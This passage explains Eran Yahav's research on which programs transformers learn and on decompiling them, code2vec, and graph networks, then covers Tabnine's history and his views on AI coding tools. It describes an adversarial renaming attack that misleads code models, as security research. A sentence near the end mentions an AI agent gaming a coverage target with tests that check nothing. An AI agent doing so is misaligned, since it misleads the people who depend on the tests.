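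Bounds on the number of training examples do exist for two smaller versions of C-RASP. The first can compare counts only with fixed numbers, not with each other, and the second does not allow counts inside counts. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced the bound for both from doubly exponential in the size of the program to singly exponential. They proved that two different programs always disagree on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". There are far fewer such descriptions than strings of the same full length.

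Their result also helps explain why transformers struggle with a limited form of parity. The language of strings with an even number of a's and at most k a's in total has a C-RASP program for any fixed k, so transformers should generalize on it, but they fail even for k = 50. The program's size grows with k, so the new upper bound on the number of examples needed is exponential in k. Checking only that a string has more than k a's takes a much smaller program, because it can store k in binary, and the bound is then polynomial in k. In the experiments, transformers generalized much better on this second task. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound does not prove that limited parity needs so many examples.

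Kraus and colleagues studied transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps let a transformer, in principle, simulate any Turing machine. But the researchers proved that if a C-RASP program with a fixed alphabet produces the steps, the whole computation stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. On this theory, intermediate steps expand what a transformer can compute much more than what it can reliably learn to do on inputs longer than those it trained on. The limit disappears if the vocabulary grows with the problem, so that each memory cell has its own marker. The proof uses an extension of C-RASP to unlimited alphabets. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives a length-generalization guarantee for that extension.

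### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

These theorems concern which programs exist and what an idealized learner would choose. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues studied what trained transformers compute. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had earlier used L* to build an automaton by querying a recurrent network. Huang and colleagues instead rewrote the entire transformer as a program and then cut the program down.

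The first step is to rewrite the transformer exactly in a dialect called D-RASP. Its selectors contain real-valued scores instead of true and false, and its aggregate operation takes a weighted average, as a real attention head does. At the input, each position's vector is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score is a product of two positions' vectors, so it expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a selector, and the head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions.

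A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines. Later layers can use all the outputs of earlier layers, along every possible path, so the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. One transformer with four layers and four heads per layer became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalization rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector. The method replaces this amount with a constant. The rewriting is exact only under this assumption, so the method works only if the replacement barely changes the transformer's predictions.

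The second step, causal pruning, removes whatever has little effect on the output. It replaces a signal inside the transformer with a constant and checks how much the predictions change. It tests all the connections together, using adjustable switches trained to leave few connections while keeping the predictions close to the original transformer's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, it first prunes whole connections between heads and layers, then splits the remaining ones into separate paths.

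The third step replaces the remaining numerical operations with simple primitives from a library, such as "select the same symbol", "select the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". The method accepts a replacement only if the program still matches the transformer well enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections onto output symbols and 19% of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the remaining operations from plots of their inputs and outputs, so many of the programs are only partly readable as code.

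Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the transformer at every position that counted in training. They trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols but measured the match on inputs of up to 150, so the program must also reproduce the transformer's behavior on inputs longer than any used in training.

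### The most-frequent-character program

The program that shrank from 16,201,616 lines ended up with three. Its task is to find the most frequent letter in a string, which is simpler than the 2021 most-freq task of listing all the letters in order of frequency. With clearer variable names, and leaving out the special treatment of markers, the program is:

```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = project(inp=shares, op=identity)
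prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Take the string "obro", with a start marker before it and a separator after it. The transformer must give its answer at the separator. The first line has no selector, so it averages evenly over all six symbols and gives the share of each. The second line multiplies the share of each letter by 10,000 and gives the two markers a score of zero:

| Symbol | Share | Score |
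|---|---|---|
| o | 2/6 | 3,333 |
| b | 1/6 | 1,667 |
| r | 1/6 | 1,667 |
| start marker | 1/6 | 0 |
| separator | 1/6 | 0 |

The third line turns the scores into probabilities. Because the scores are so far apart, o gets practically all of the probability. The full program for a smaller transformer with one layer and four heads had 56 lines, and it reduced to an equivalent program of three lines.

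The program for copying distinct symbols first records the preceding symbol at each position. It then finds the position whose preceding symbol is the one it has just written, and outputs the symbol there. The sorting program looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. The 2021 RASP sorting program instead counted how many tokens belong before each token.

The program for brackets nested at most four deep compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share represents a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share. RASP programs find the length of the input in much the same way.

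### When decompilation works

The main experiments support the conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when they have learned short programs:

| Type of task | Generalized to longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalize were parity, binary addition and copying with repeated symbols. In the five formal languages where the transformers generalized but decompilation failed, their predictions depended on the true layer normalization. One of the five was the language of brackets nested at most three deep. Decompilation succeeded for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, which suggests the obstacle was the particular trained transformer rather than the language.

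Generalization and decompilation were less closely linked when Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers per algorithmic task from different random starting points. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten generalized, but two could be decompiled. On copying strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols repeats, all ten generalized, but only seven could be decompiled. At least two of the published programs met the 90% criterion after pruning but fell below it after the last step, to 80% and 86%.

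The criterion may also account for part of the link, because a program has to match the transformer's mistakes on long inputs, and those may not follow any simple rule. Huang and colleagues checked this with six transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they measured the match only on inputs of up to 50 symbols, they could decompile three of the six, so the criterion explains only some of the failures.

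These transformers were all small GPT-2-style models with one to four layers, and each learned a single synthetic task. Huang and colleagues have not tested the method on whole language models, and they doubt that such a model could be reduced to a short program, because its training data are so varied. They think a language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. For example, the two steps of the copying program form a mechanism called an induction head, which researchers have also found in real language models.

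### Does a transformer have one correct program?

Different programs can give the same answers, so matching a transformer's behavior does not show which program it uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied this with the task of checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and hard-coded each as a transformer. They then used a technique from Rohan Gupta and colleagues to make 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

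Sun and Toneva's method compares the internal vectors of two transformers without first working out either one's algorithm. It tests whether one transformer resembles variants of the other as closely as those variants resemble each other. The score is near 1 if the method cannot tell the two groups apart and near 0 if they are clearly different. Transformers with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. So transformers that behave almost identically can use different algorithms, and comparing their internal vectors can reveal the difference.

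After calibrating the method on RASP models, Sun and Toneva applied it to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them, which is consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

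Decompilation uses a transformer's weights and interventions inside it, which provide more evidence than behavior alone, but it does not always lead to a single program. For copying strings without repeated pairs, decompiling seven transformers produced four different programs. One stores every combination of three symbols in a large table, while another uses only select and aggregate. For the most-frequent-letter task, decompiling ten transformers produced the same program each time, although pruning had left seven different circuits.

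The same transformer can yield different programs, depending on how much accuracy one gives up to make the program shorter. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with different settings on 21 transformers and kept the runs that matched the original transformer on more than 90% of inputs. For 10 of the 21, all the kept runs gave the same program.

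## Models of code, Tabnine and his views on AI coding tools

Alongside his research on what neural networks compute, Yahav has spent more than a decade building models that analyze and generate code. That work led to his company, Tabnine, and most of his public statements are about AI coding tools of the kind it sold.

In 2014 Veselin Raychev, Martin Vechev and Yahav treated the calls in a program like the words of a sentence. Their system learned from existing code which calls tend to follow one another, and it filled gaps in a new program with likely sequences of calls. The neural models that followed were weak at first, and Yahav later recalled that they struggled even to produce correct syntax.

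### Predicting a method's name

In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network to name Java methods using only the code in their bodies. A method is a piece of code that does one job, and programmers usually give it a descriptive name. For a loop that copies an array back to front, the network suggested `reverseArray`, although the word "reverse" appears nowhere in the code.

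The network works in five steps:

1. A parser turns the method into a syntax tree. The inner nodes are constructs such as loops and assignments, and the leaves are mostly names and values.
2. The program collects pairs of leaves together with the path through the tree that connects them.
3. The network looks up a learned vector for each leaf and for the path, and combines the three into one vector cᵢ.
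4. It compares each cᵢ with a learned attention vector a. This gives the weights αᵢ = exp(cᵢ·a) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ·a), and the weighted average v = Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ represents the whole method.
5. From v it computes a probability for every name in its vocabulary.

Alon and colleagues trained their network on 14 million methods and scored its predictions word by word, so `linesCount` counts as correct for `countLines`. The F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing words, was 58.4. The best earlier system, which used similar paths without a neural network, scored 49.9. Replacing attention with a plain average lowered the network's score to 49.4. Alon and colleagues shuffled the files of all projects before splitting them into training and test sets, which made the test easier because most of the test files came from projects that were also in the training data.

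It also relied heavily on the names programmers had chosen. Without the paths it still scored 40.6, but without the names and values at the leaves it scored only 12.3. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) exploited this weakness. Code2vec labeled one sorting method `sort` with 98.5% probability. Renaming a single variable from `array` to `ttypes` changed the label to `contains`, with 99.97% probability, but did not change what the program did.

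To find such names, their attack keeps the network's weights fixed and calculates which new variable name would most increase the probability of a chosen wrong answer. It tries that name and repeats if necessary. Across several models, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer up to 89% of the time and some wrong answer up to 94%. The attacker needs access to the model or to a good imitation of it. Some defenses greatly reduced the success rate but also reduced accuracy by about 2% in relative terms.

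Yahav made his clearest statement on interpretability before this attack, in *From Programs to Interpretable Deep Models and Back* (2018). He wrote that the attention weights give some insight into what drives a prediction, but that recurrent networks need a different approach, automata extraction. He added that the question of what such models have learned had become more important, and more subtle, as he gained experience with them. The renaming attack shows how little the weights reveal, since they show which paths mattered for one prediction but not that a new variable name would overturn it.

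Later models from his group generated short descriptions of code (code2seq), filled in missing parts of a syntax tree (structural language models) and predicted a programmer's next edit. The group also worked on code search and on reverse engineering binaries (compiled programs).

### Two results on graph networks

Programs can also be represented as graphs. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node updates its vector using its neighbors' vectors, so information needs k layers to travel k steps. The number of nodes within k steps can grow exponentially with k, but all the information they send has to fit into one fixed-size vector. Alon and Yahav (2020) named this problem over-squashing in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*. In their test, the root of a binary tree had to find the matching leaf, and at depth 5 none of the networks could fully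 fit even the training data. Connecting all nodes to each other in the last layer reduced the error on a chemistry benchmark by 42%. The practical importance of over-squashing is now disputed. *Position* (2026) reports experiments in which reducing it did not consistently improve accuracy.

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a flaw in the graph attention network (GAT), in which each node i scores its neighbors j to decide how much weight to give them. Their corrected version, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

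GAT: score(i, j) = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ, Whⱼ])

GATv2: score(i, j) = a · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ, hⱼ])

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the nodes' vectors, W and a are learned, and LeakyReLU is a function that always increases with its input. In GAT, the product with a is a sum of one term that depends only on i and another that depends only on j, so the neighbor with the largest second term scores highest for every i. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU after W but before a, so the score no longer splits this way and different nodes can rank the same neighbors differently. On a lookup task that requires different rankings, a GAT with one attention head could not fit the training data, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on training and test data.

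### From Codota to Tricentis

Yahav and Dror Weiss, an old friend from military service, founded the company as Codota in 2013, according to CTech's *Tricentis acquires Israeli AI startup Tabnine*. (DevClass' *Can you trust AI to test AI-generated code?* gives 2015, and Yahav recalls starting around 2014.) Their first prototype took a fragment of a program and returned a larger program containing it. In 2019 Codota bought Tabnine, a Canadian startup with a code completion tool, and in 2021 it renamed itself Tabnine. It raised $55 million in total.

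Tabnine later focused on selling large companies software that gives AI agents information about each company's code, documents and tasks. In 2025 it laid off 15 of its 80 employees. On July 30, 2026, Tricentis (2026), a software testing company, announced that it had bought Tabnine. CTech put the price at tens of millions of dollars. Tabnine still supports existing customers but accepts no new ones, according to DevTools Review's *Cody vs Tabnine (2026)* (2026).

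A May 27 press release from Tabnine (2026) still described Yahav as co-CEO. Tricentis's announcement quoted Weiss but did not mention Yahav, and searches found nothing about his role since the sale.

### From single lines to whole tasks

Yahav gave his interviews on AI coding as a Tabnine executive, and the company sold most of what he recommended in them. The interviews record what he thought and what he saw among customers, but they are not independent evidence that his approach works.

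Around the start of 2022, in Changelog's *AI-assisted development is here to stay*, he argued that AI coding tools should make short suggestions. In his view "programming is actually mostly discovering the spec", because people find out what they want by writing code and seeing what it does. Only the programmer can judge whether a suggestion fits, so the programmer is the bottleneck. A programmer can judge one line in a moment, but checking thirty lines means reading someone else's code for subtle bugs.

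Tabnine first tried showing five complete snippets in a side panel. Yahav expected the panel to amaze people, but users hated it because comparing the snippets was extra work. Tabnine later revealed longer predictions line by line. Yahav said that guiding programmers through a fixed sequence gives them "an illusion of control", a feeling he considered important.

By April 2025 Yahav had come to use the chat window for almost everything, even one-line changes, which he told Software Engineering Radio was "against my better judgment in a sense". He described AI coding as a scale of delegation, from completing a line to building a whole application from one paragraph of instructions. The more an engineer delegates, the harder it is to trust the result, and he doubted that anyone would review 30,000 generated lines. In 2022 he had kept suggestions short because generated code was hard to read,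 and by 2025 he was building automatic checks for the same reason.

### Why agents need an organization's context

KMWorld quoted Yahav in 2024 as saying that most coding assistants give good but generic recommendations because they have no information about the organization using them. A year later he called the language model an "ignorant genius". For example, if a task calls for a button that updates employee details, a general model may write a perfect new service even though the company already has one. In *Even high-quality code can lead to tech debt*, a December 2024 episode of The Stack Overflow Podcast, he argued that such code, however good in isolation, is technical debt, meaning that it makes later work harder.

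The context has to be selective. He said customers would offer to connect Tabnine to 30 million lines of code, then decide that nobody should look at 27 million of them. Without guidance, the AI would imitate the way the company worked 20 years ago. The newest code is not always the best example either, since some companies keep an older project as their showpiece.

In 2022 Yahav wanted each team to train a model on its own code, but by 2025 Tabnine mostly used general models from other companies and looked up relevant material for each request. He made his strongest claim in 2026, when he said in Pulse 2.0's *Tabnine* that the central failure of AI in large companies "isn't capability, it's context".

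Context is probably a real obstacle, but there is little public evidence that it matters more than capability. Tricentis reports that Tabnine's context software made AI up to twice as accurate for some customers, but that is the best case, and the announcement does not explain how accuracy was measured. Such a figure also cannot show which of the two matters more.

### Checking the output

Yahav uses "trust" mainly to mean confidence that code does what someone asked for. His example is a program that should fetch all employee records but returns only the first hundred, because it never requests the next page from the database.

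In 2024 Yahav said that a language model's judgment of code is "to a large degree, immaterial", because it reflects the average of human knowledge and not how a particular company works. Tabnine instead drew up rules from a company's past code and reviews, asked people to approve them, and checked new code against them. One such rule might require a project to serve files only from a certain storage service.

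Tabnine was also developing an agent that would write tests until they covered a set share of the code. Yahav acknowledged that without a specification, a failing test does not show whether the code or the test is wrong, and that generated tests tend to fit whatever the existing code does. Similarly, the rules are good at catching broken conventions, but they can't catch the missing employee records unless someone knows how many there should be.

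How much checking a program needs depends on what it is for. In 2024 Yahav thought someone could probably build a simple web application from prompts alone, without caring about the details of the code. He would not do the same for a nuclear reactor's software, where people need to read, maintain and defend every part.

Yahav's examples are honest mistakes, such as a missed page or a duplicated service. An agent could also cheat, for example by reaching a coverage target with tests that run the code but check nothing, and knowing the company better would not solve that problem. Yahav did say that people must make sure generated tests are meaningful and do not cover the code in trivial ways. A search found no statement from him on AI safety or the wider risks of AI.

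### Licensed data and private deployment

In 2022 Tabnine trained its general model only on code with permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache, which allow reuse under few conditions. It left out code under the GPL, including the Linux kernel. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a derived program to use the same terms. Yahav said that the legal position was unclear, that he did not want to use people's work in a way that offended them, and that there was enough permissively licensed code anyway. He doubted that ten predicted words could infringe on anyone's work, but said that copying ten lines verbatim from the kernel would clearly violate its license. He did not expect lawsuits, though he stressed that he was no lawyer. Later that year, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the Copilot coding tool.

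By 2025 Tabnine also offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose training data it did not control. Customers could still choose a model trained only on permissively licensed code. For the other models, Tabnine compared the output with public code and could flag or block close matches. This protects customers from copying by accident, but it does not address Yahav's earlier concern about whether programmers object to the training itself.

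His case for privacy changed in a similar way. In 2022 he promised that code would never leave a programmer's own machine without permission. By 2025 the models ran mostly on servers because they needed specialized chips. In 2026 he instead emphasized that a company could run everything on its own premises, even with no outside connection. He called this a basic requirement for customers in defense, government and finance. Both the privacy promise and Tabnine's business had shifted from individual programmers to employers. In 2022 he said that Tabnine had no salespeople and grew through programmers who liked the product, but by 2025 he described it as "enterprise first".

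### What stays with engineers

Yahav has consistently said that AI will not replace software engineers, but his view of what their work will be has changed. In 2022 he thought a tool could write a whole function only if the function was very routine, and that the programmer would usually have to refine the result. In 2024 he expected agents to take over much of the low-level coding, and described the engineer's job as "solving business problems using software". In 2025 and 2026 he predicted that every engineer would lead a team of specialized AI engineers.

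His underlying argument, that the hard part is finding out what to build, is difficult to test. In most coding tests, someone has already decided what counts as success, so the results provide little evidence about who will make that decision in ordinary projects.

Yahav said in 2024 that homework should ask students to judge whether a piece of code is a good solution, since generating code is no longer the obstacle. He rejected a return to pencil-and-paper exams. In 2025 he advised working engineers to add documentation and choose more meaningful names for functions and parameters, because both future colleagues and future AI systems will read them.
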